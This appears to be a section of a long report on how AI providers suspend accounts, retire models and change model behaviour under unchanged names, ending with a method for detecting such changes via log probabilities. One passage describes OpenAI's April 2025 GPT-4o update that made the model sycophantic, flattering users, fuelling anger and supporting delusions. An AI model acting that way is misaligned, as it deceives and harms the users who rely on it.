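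Anthropic's current *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* describes a separate appeal route for organizations. A member of a paused organization can log in and click a button to request a review. Banned users can export their data without contacting anyone, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. An export would have saved Belo's conversation histories but not its integrations. Anthropic also warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

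OpenAI confirmed on its status page that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". The incident lasted less than three hours on June 5, 2026, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), and OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners. It did not say how many accounts were affected.

### Why accurate systems still suspend innocent customers

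An automated enforcement system can classify nearly every account correctly even though about half of the accounts it suspends are innocent. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's one million accounts are abusive, and its system suspends 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would suspend 950 abusive accounts and 999 innocent ones.

The system catches 950 abusive accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 innocent accounts, which is 999. If the provider suspends everyone the system flags, 999 of the 1,949 suspensions, or about 51%, hit innocent customers. In general,

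innocent share of suspensions = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

where p is the share of accounts that are abusive, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Better detection hardly helps, because the problem comes from the huge number of innocent accounts. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Abusive accounts suspended | Innocent accounts suspended | Innocent share |
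|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| 1% of accounts are abusive | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| Staff review every flag, clearing 90% of the innocent accounts and 5% of the abusive ones | 903 | 100 | 10% |

Human review helps about as much as cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth, and staff need to examine only 1,949 accounts out of a million. It works only if reviewers assess the evidence independently. A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the system leaves the result close to 51%.

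Suspending whole organizations increases the risk to each employee. If each of 60 colleagues has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and one alarm closes all their accounts, the organization's chance of losing access is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%. For 1,000 colleagues, it is 63%. This assumes that the alarms are independent. A provider would presumably require more than one alarm, and Anthropic mentioned many signals in its email to Belo, but 60 people doing similar work could also trigger the same false alarm together.

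The real figures are less alarming than the example, though hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans between January and June 2026. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the appealed bans, or 0.4% of all bans.

The share of wrongful bans is probably between 0.4% and 11%. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do, so 11% is likely too high. But some innocent people give up or never see the form, so 0.4% is likely too low. Abusers who register accounts in bulk could make up far more than 0.1% of all accounts, which would put the innocent share well below half. The figures do not separate businesses from individuals, so they give no error rate for customers like Belo.

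Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, about an eighth of the 2026 figure. In that period there were 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it corrected more of them.

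### The provider's case for acting fast

A provider that waits until it is certain before closing an account lets real abuse continue. Anthropic filed 15,079 reports with the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. Most concerned files that matched known images of child sexual abuse, and few people would want the provider to give notice in those cases. If someone is using a model to write malware, even a day's warning would give them time to finish the work or move it to another account.

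Explanations can also help abusers evade detection. If a provider told a fraudster that it had noticed forty accounts paying with the same card, the fraudster would use a different card for each account next time.

Explaining each ban individually would also be expensive. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. At five minutes per explanation, that would take about 650 people working eight-hour days, seven days a week. Like the banks' smallest clients, most banned accounts probably bring in too little money to cover the expense.

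These arguments are much weaker for a company like Belo. A provider could name the policy without revealing how it detected the violation, and it could suspend one employee's account while it investigated. It could also review appeals more carefully than individual bans, because there are far fewer appeals. At 30 minutes each, the 2,200 appeals a day would take about 140 people, and appeals from businesses alone would take fewer. For suspected violations less urgent than malware or child abuse, calling a paying customer first would delay enforcement very little.

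Customers who use a model through a vendor have the least protection. Anthropic warns API customers based on violations across their entire API account. If the claims vendor serves all its clients through one account, one client's misuse counts against the vendor. Anthropic would warn the vendor, which might not know which client was responsible unless it kept separate records. If Anthropic then closed the account, the claims firm would have no account of its own from which to appeal.

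## The 2026 shutdown of OpenAI's Assistants API and other announced retirements

OpenAI shut down its Assistants API on August 26, 2026, a year after formally notifying developers. Those who had built on the API had plenty of time to plan, unlike Belo, which had no warning when Anthropic closed its accounts. Firms that used the API through another company's product had less control, because the vendor decided whether and how to replace the API.

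### What ended and what replaced it

The Assistants API gave customers access to OpenAI's models and kept their settings and conversations on OpenAI's servers. An assistant was a saved combination of a model, instructions and tools. A thread was a stored conversation, and a run applied an assistant to a thread. An online shop could create a thread for each visitor without storing the messages itself.

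In March 2025, OpenAI first described its plan to shut down the Assistants API. Its *New tools for building agents* (2025) gave mid-2026 as the target and promised a guide that would let developers "preserve all their data". According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released a new interface for stored conversations on August 20, 2025, so the replacement could now do everything the old API did. ClonePartner's *OpenAI Assistants API shutdown* dates the formal notice to August 26. In the email, which a customer copied into the Zoho forum post *Deprecation Notice*, OpenAI said it would add no new features or models to the old API before the shutdown.

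The shutdown ended the interface but not the models behind it. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the replacement, the Responses API, uses prompts instead of assistants, conversations instead of threads, and responses instead of runs. Developers' own software now also has to manage retries, long histories and the model's use of tools. A vendor's software could create assistants automatically, perhaps one for each client, but developers can create prompts only in OpenAI's dashboard.

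The stored conversations were the most urgent part of the move. Before the shutdown, developers could run OpenAI's sample script to copy a thread's text and linked images into a new conversation. They can no longer retrieve those messages through the API, and OpenAI tells them to use copies they have stored themselves. The 2025 promise about data therefore helped only developers who acted before the deadline.

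Some developers who followed the guide will have to move again. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was deprecating prompts, less than a year after introducing them and twelve weeks before the Assistants API closed. Developers can avoid this second move by keeping the instructions in their own code.

### How the shutdown reached small firms

Zapier lets people without programming skills connect online services into automated workflows called Zaps. A travel agency might use one to send each enquiry to an OpenAI assistant and email the answer to the customer. That Zap would have stopped working on August 26, even if the agency had never heard of the Assistants API.

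Zapier's *Important update* explains that Zapier automatically converted Zaps that held a conversation with an assistant, but left them switched off until their owners reviewed them. Customers had to manually rebuild Zaps that created an assistant, searched for one or uploaded files to one. Another version of the update told customers they did not need to do anything about the converted Zaps. If the travel agency read only that version, it could have been waiting for answers from a workflow that was switched off.

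OpenWidget, which makes a chat tool for websites, decided not to support OpenAI's replacement. Its notice *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), last updated on August 19, told customers that the feature would end on August 25 and that they would lose access to their assistant's chat history. OpenAI had given a year's notice, but a customer who first heard of the shutdown from this update got six days' notice.

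Sometimes the notice goes to someone who cannot act on it. The Zoho customer received OpenAI's email but used the API through Zoho's integration, and so had to ask on the forum what to do.

Several retirements can also come close together. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) lists four OpenAI retirements within five weeks, including that of the Atlas browser and the removal of the o3 model from ChatGPT.

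### How much notice providers give and how long models last

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. The two retirements it announced in the first half of 2025 came with about six months' notice, but all six announcements since December 2025 gave 60 to 62 days. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

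Google Cloud usually sets a stable model's retirement date when it releases the model, and it closes the model to new customers one month before that date, according to *Model versions*. Notice of retirements on Google's separate Gemini API varies more. Google gave 103 days' notice for Gemini 2.0 but only 11 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It gave none for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it deprecated on October 8, 2026, 56 days after release, when it began sending the model's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

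OpenAI's notice periods have exceptions for safety and compliance, according to the current version of AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which applies OpenAI's terms to GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock. Early versions of OpenAI's products can be short-lived. OpenAI announced the deprecation of GPT-4.5, a research preview, 46 days after releasing it. It announced the deprecation of Agent Builder, a tool for designing automated workflows, eight months after release.

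| Provider | Notice policy | Notice in practice | Median life of retired models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Set periods, with exceptions for safety and compliance | One year for the Assistants API | no figure |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | 60 to 62 days since December 2025 | 14 months |
| Google | On Google Cloud, a retirement date usually set at release | On the Gemini API, from none to 103 days in the cases above | 12 months |

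Anthropic's median covers the 11 retired Claude models with a date in their identifier, which lasted 12 to 25 months from that date to retirement. The date can be slightly earlier than the public release, so customers may have had a little less time. Google's median covers nine models from Gemini 1.0 to 2.0, which lasted 12 to 16 months.

Anthropic seems to be retiring Claude models sooner than it used to. The median time to retirement was about 16 months for models dated 2024 and 13 months for those dated 2025. But the 2025 figure leaves out models that are still running, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, so the real decline is probably smaller.

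Providers also postpone retirements. In April 2026 Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on its cloud from June 17 to October 16, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. In September it extended Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by more than five months, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Vendors have to track these changes and tell their users. Soracom told users of its automation tool to replace both 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash by June 17 in *End of Support for Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google Gemini 2.5 Flash*. Unless Soracom later corrected the date, those users worked to a deadline four months too early.

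### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. A model takes up memory on specialized chips even when few people use it, because the chips must hold its weights before it can answer. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026, when it limited Gemini 2.5 on its API to people who had already used it.

The capacity to keep old models running depends partly on price, so some could presumably stay in service if enough customers paid for the chips. On Bedrock, a provider can charge more for an old model during its last months, and a customer can privately arrange with the provider to keep using it after its official end date.

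Maintenance probably mattered more for the Assistants API. OpenAI described the replacement as more flexible, faster and easier to use. Keeping both would also have required OpenAI to make every new model and tool work with two interfaces that did the same job.

Safety can also be a reason to retire a model. If a provider discovers a new way around its safeguards, it has to protect every model it still serves, and newer models may resist misuse better. But Anthropic lists safety risks among the downsides of retiring models.

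### GPT-4o and the preservation of weights

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Many users missed the older model's warmer style, and OpenAI restored the model to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The model remained available through the API both times, so businesses could keep using software that relied on it even though their staff lost access in ChatGPT.

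After the complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for only six months. It could do so quickly because it was still running the model for API customers.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point but has given no date. Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, but the commitment gives deployers no right to use the model or download a copy.

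### One model, several retirement dates

The 143-day gap between Claude 3 Haiku's retirement from Anthropic's API and its end on Bedrock applies only to some of Amazon's data centre regions, including its main US ones. In others, such as Mumbai and Singapore, the model was due to end on November 13, and in central Canada on November 27, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS marked the model for retirement in those regions only 31 to 43 days before these dates, although its general minimum notice was six months.

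A host can also retire a model before the provider does. In May 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* listed May 31 as the end date for Claude Opus 4 on Bedrock, 15 days before Anthropic's date. Bedrock customers had known that date since October 2025, though, while Anthropic announced its date only in April 2026.

| Model | Retirement from Anthropic's API | End date on Bedrock | Bedrock compared with Anthropic |
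|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | June 15, 2026 | May 31, 2026 | 15 days earlier |
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | September 10 to November 27, 2026, depending on region | 143 to 221 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | June 15, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 121 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | April 8, 2027 | 129 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | January 8, 2027 | 156 days later |

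A later retirement date on Bedrock does not help every customer. New customers cannot start using a model that AWS has marked for retirement, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A deployer that keeps an old model on Bedrock only as a backup could therefore lose access before it needs the model.

Other hosts give less time. DigitalOcean normally emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust this for commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS now gives either six months or 45 days for most models launched since September 7, 2026.

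### What a migration costs

Suppose an organization has 40 workflows that use the same model, and retesting each one on a new model takes two person-days. These figures are illustrative. One migration takes 80 person-days, and if each model lasts 18 months, the yearly average is

40 workflows × 2 person-days ÷ 1.5 years ≈ 53 person-days a year.

If a model lasts 14 months, the median for Claude models, the average rises to about 69 person-days. The work also comes all at once. A 60-day notice period has about 42 working days, and two people would have to spend nearly all of them on retesting.

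The amount of migration work depends on how long a model remains available after an organization adopts it, which is usually less than the model's full life. The automation company Make warned its customers that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after June 15, 2026, and its *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* recommended switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic may retire that model as early as February 17, 2027, in which case a customer that switched on June 15 would have to switch again after eight months. At that pace, an organization with 40 workflows would spend 120 person-days a year on migration if each workflow took two person-days to move.

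Two days per workflow may be too few if the new model needs different settings. For example, Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 removed temperature, a setting that controls how much a model varies its answers. Requests that include it now return an error. Google deprecated the same setting in July. If a developer changed only the model's name, its requests could fail.

### Work that depends on a validated version

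Some organizations have to show that a particular version of a model is good enough before they use it. Suppose a hospital tests a tool that summarizes patient records on 500 cases, and two doctors spend ten minutes each on every case. That takes about 21 working days of doctors' time, compared with two days for an ordinary workflow. When the provider retires the model, the doctors have to repeat the test on its replacement, because the earlier results apply only to the old version.

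In 2011 guidance, US supervisors told banks to validate the models they buy from vendors as well as their own. If a bank's reviewers need three months to approve a replacement, 60 days' notice is too short unless they start before the provider announces the retirement.

Privacy rules can leave a customer with no acceptable replacement. In a Google forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app wrote that its AI processing had to stay in Canada, where it used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developer reported that the recommended newer models seemed to be available only through global, US or EU locations. More time would have solved this problem only if Google also began offering a newer model in Canada.

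Researchers need the original model because they can repeat an experiment exactly only on the same version. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down its Codex coding model, although many published studies had relied on it. After researchers objected, OpenAI kept it available to them. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring its models interrupts ongoing and comparative studies. Even on a newer Claude model, researchers can no longer set the temperature to zero, which many did to make answers more repeatable.

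## Model behaviour that changes under an unchanged name

A provider can change how a model behaves without changing its name or giving customers a date, as an announced retirement would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published an account of such a change. OpenAI had retrained a model, Anthropic had introduced faults and poor settings in the software around its models, and Google had pointed a date-stamped model name to a newer version.

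### What pinning fixes

The table shows which kinds of change pinning can prevent.

| What changes | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI retrains GPT-4o | Yes, if the provider leaves the snapshot alone |
| Numerical precision | A host stores the weights less exactly to save memory | Not reliably, because most hosts do not disclose the precision |
| System prompt | Anthropic tells its coding tool to write shorter replies | No, if the prompt is part of the provider's own product |
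| Safety classifier | Anthropic adds a filter to Fable 5 | No |
| Routing | A fault misdirects some requests | No |
| Product surface | A chatbot moves to a newer version of its model | No, because its users generally cannot choose a snapshot |

A host can also reduce a model's numerical precision by storing each weight with fewer bits, a technique called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves three quarters of the memory, but the rounding can change the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall count quantization as a change to the model itself, yet the model's name usually doesn't indicate it. Of the seven hosts they examined, only Together AI publishes the precision of each model. Both Together AI and Groq serve gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but Groq does not disclose its number format, so a customer cannot tell whether the two services are equivalent.

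A provider can change how a product behaves without retraining the model, by changing the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modified prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. A deployer that uses an API and writes its own system prompt is less exposed to this kind of change than one that builds on a provider's finished product.

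Providers can also change, without releasing a new snapshot, which documents a model searches, which tools it can call and how much computing it uses for an answer.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates in under a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same name. An update that month made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

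OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to how the company trained the update. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score that combines signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

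OpenAI's checks before releasing the update mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after users complained, OpenAI could see there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and that paying users were to follow later that day. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

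OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

All of this concerns ChatGPT, where a business could not ask for the previous version. A business that had pinned an older GPT-4o snapshot through the API should have kept the older behaviour, because the fault came from retraining.

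### Anthropic's reports on Claude

Anthropic has explained two periods of poor quality, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, neither of which involved new weights.

| Problem | Dates | Length | Models | Reached the API? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that degraded some replies | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 30 days | Sonnet 4 | Yes |
| Separate bug that degraded some replies | August 26 to September 5, 2025 | 10 days | Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3 | Yes |
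| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20, 2026 | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No |

The 2025 entries come from Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), which describes the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests as small but rising from August 29. Chishti and colleagues summarize the later engineering report on three bugs. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another bug inserted stray non-English characters into replies.

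Users noticed the bugs first, and Anthropic credited their detailed reports with helping to isolate them. It opened the incident in early September, about a month after the longer bug began, and published its technical explanation on September 17. It denied that it ever deliberately lowers quality because of high demand. Pinning a model version would not have protected anyone, because the faults were in the systems that served the models.

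A fault that damages only a small share of replies is hard for a customer to find. Suppose a bug spoils 1% of the claims firm's 800 daily drafts for 23 working days, or about 180 drafts in total. An auditor who checks 100 drafts at random from that period has a 37% chance of finding no bad ones, and one or two bad drafts would look like the model's ordinary mistakes.

The 2026 problems affected Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the first problem began when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the product. Users could change the setting, but most left it alone. After users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, Anthropic reversed the change.

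The bug that deleted earlier reasoning came from an attempt to save money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit are available later. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the software cleared it at every later step of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

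The instruction to write less set a limit of 100 words for Claude's final replies, unless a task needed more detail, and 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without finding a problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction at once.

Because these changes affected different users on different dates, together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its own tests and everyday use did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Some of its staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. In late April, Anthropic published its explanation, reset subscribers' usage limits, and credited users who had sent specific, reproducible examples.

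Deployers that sent requests directly to the API had none of these problems. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for making programs that carry out tasks with Claude, was among the affected products, so deployers that had built on it may have had the problems even if they had pinned the same snapshot as those using the API directly.

### Google's redirected preview

On April 4, 2025, Google released a paid preview named gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. Because the name included a date, a developer could reasonably have taken it for a fixed snapshot. On May 6, Google released a newer version, 05-06, and began sending requests for the old name to the new version.

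This was a planned upgrade. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) promised better programming and fewer errors when the model called other software. Near the end, Kilpatrick mentioned that the March name now pointed to the May version, so "no action is required". Developers therefore had no notice period and no way to stay on the March version under that name.

The redirection was easy to miss. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Willison describes rushing out a software update to support the new name, then reading at the end of Google's post that the update was unnecessary. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a customer who believed they were still using the March version asked when Google would discontinue it. Another user replied that Google had withdrawn it weeks earlier, except for Vertex customers.

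The change also reached people who had no contract with Google. In *Discussion of gemini-2.5-pro-05-06*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user wrote that the model no longer understood the kinds of tasks they had given it before. When they asked for the March version, another user replied that Google redirected everyone automatically. A third said Cursor was still showing the old name.

Developers could check which model had produced a response by reading the modelVersion field in Google's API. One developer checked on May 7, found that the March model was still in use, and asked why in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Someone replied that Google had redirected only the paid preview. The developer was using a free experimental version with a slightly different name, so free users kept the older model for a while after paying customers had lost it.

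On June 26 Google redirected both preview names again, this time to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it later set December 2 as the shutdown date for both. On that schedule, the March name would last 242 days, pointing to the original model for 32 days, the May version for 51 and the stable version for 159.

Google disclosed the redirection with a version and a date, so it does not count as a silent update, but it had the same effect on customers who missed the post. Google redirects requests for generally available models as well as previews. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was less than five months old, and started sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

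### What providers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well customers could learn of such changes from public information. It scores nine providers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement policies, safety tests and terms of use. The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere scored 22, but it had no comparable chatbot, so the chatbot questions did not apply and it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did.

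| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents snapshots that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Describes behaviour changes in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Permits benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
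| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The figure for behaviour changes is uncertain because the paper's text gives four providers, while the score printed beside it is 3/9.

A thorough safety report does not establish which model a customer receives. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but API customers request models by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not match its results to any of these names. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 comes closer by stating that Anthropic tested the final released snapshot, though some results are the highest scores across several internal versions. Customers must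 still rely on Anthropic's assurance that the model they use today is the one in the report.

Outsiders could investigate by testing the models, but by Abraham and Bucknall's count six of the nine providers restrict this. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid using their services to build competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could also discourage benchmarking. That reading may be too strict, because when Anthropic cut off OpenAI under its competing-products clause in 2025, it said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking.

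The alias deepseek-chat covered ten releases in nineteen months, or about one new model every two months. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, so the updates were not silent, but a deployer using only the alias had to read the notes to know which model it was running.

Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four on the questions, and Fireworks AI scored two. Replicate and Groq both scored three, but they handle model changes differently. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files do, and keeps old versions available. No other host or provider in the sample offers anything equivalent. Groq sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

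One person assigned the scorecard's ratings. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed. The scorecard also measures what providers disclose rather than what they do, so a provider that never changed a model but published little would score badly. Abraham and Bucknall use the results to argue for rules on when providers must disclose a change.

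### The 2023 study of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, provided early evidence of changing behaviour. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The share of answers to programming tasks that ran directly as code fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

This drop does not show that GPT-4 had become worse, though people often cite it as proof. The test checked whether the entire reply would run, so a reply failed if the model added a sentence of explanation or some formatting marks, even when the program inside it was correct. The model's behaviour had changed, but its ability to write correct code may not have. The difference hardly mattered to a deployer whose software ran the replies automatically, since the software would have broken either way.

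The study is also weak evidence of silent updates. Chishti and colleagues say the drop happened without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were openly different. Only customers using an alias could have moved from one to the other without noticing.

Another weakness of comparing answers is that a model can answer the same question differently by chance. In their small trial of Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They suspected a silent change to Anthropic's infrastructure but could not rule out chance. Asking many more questions reduces this problem but costs more. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

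### How log-probability tracking works

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method, which uses the probabilities behind an answer instead of the answer itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs can return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. A token with a 50% probability has a log probability of about −0.69, and less likely tokens have lower values.

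These numbers are more informative than the chosen word. If a model's preferred first word falls from 67% to 50%, it may well choose the same word as before, but its log probability drops noticeably. The values also vary slightly between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches and on different chips. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
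2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring plus and minus signs, and average these differences across all tokens.
5. Mix the replies from both periods, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the same number again. Do this many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

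In symbols, the number calculated in step 4 is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods.

Suppose three tokens average −0.4, −1.6 and −2.9 in the first week and −0.7, −1.2 and −2.7 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so S is 0.3. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits produce an S that large, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the tester concludes that something has changed.

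### Accuracy and cost

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all, by training the models a little further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They then compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One compares the share of correct answers to 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known test of knowledge. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer replies to 25 prompts.

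Accuracy here is the chance that a method gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5, and a perfect method would have an accuracy of 1.

| Method | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
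| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking clearly outperformed Model Equality Testing, but its overall lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the two intervals overlap. It was better at finding very small changes, though. It reliably detected when a model had lost about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed a loss of one in sixteen and Model Equality Testing a loss of half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of extra training that changes a model very little.

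The largest model in this test had eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models most businesses pay for, so the accuracy figures may not hold exactly for those larger models. The method should still cost less on them, because it needs only a token or two of input and a token or two of output.

### Changes found at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider or host, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They couldn't know when a real change occurred, so they set a demanding threshold. They flagged a change only if S rose above 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

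| Provider or host | Changes found | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
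| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

The method found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate for the whole sample, it would have found about six. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI made no large changes to those models. It also qualifies the scorecard's result, since an outside test found OpenAI's models stable even though customers could not verify them from the company's documents. Finding no changes at DeepSeek means little, because the test covered only one endpoint there for about a month.

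Open-weight models account for 34 of the 37 changes. The host decides how to run these models, and it can switch to a lower precision, new software or different chips without changing the name. They can therefore be less stable than customers might expect, given that anyone can keep a copy of the weights. At Crusoe, one DeepSeek model's most likely first token changed.

Some of the changes may have been harmless. At Chutes, one model's probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to how the host splits words into tokens. Two of the 37 changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower.

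Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about changes they had detected. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a specific change, so all 37 remain suspected.

### What the method cannot detect

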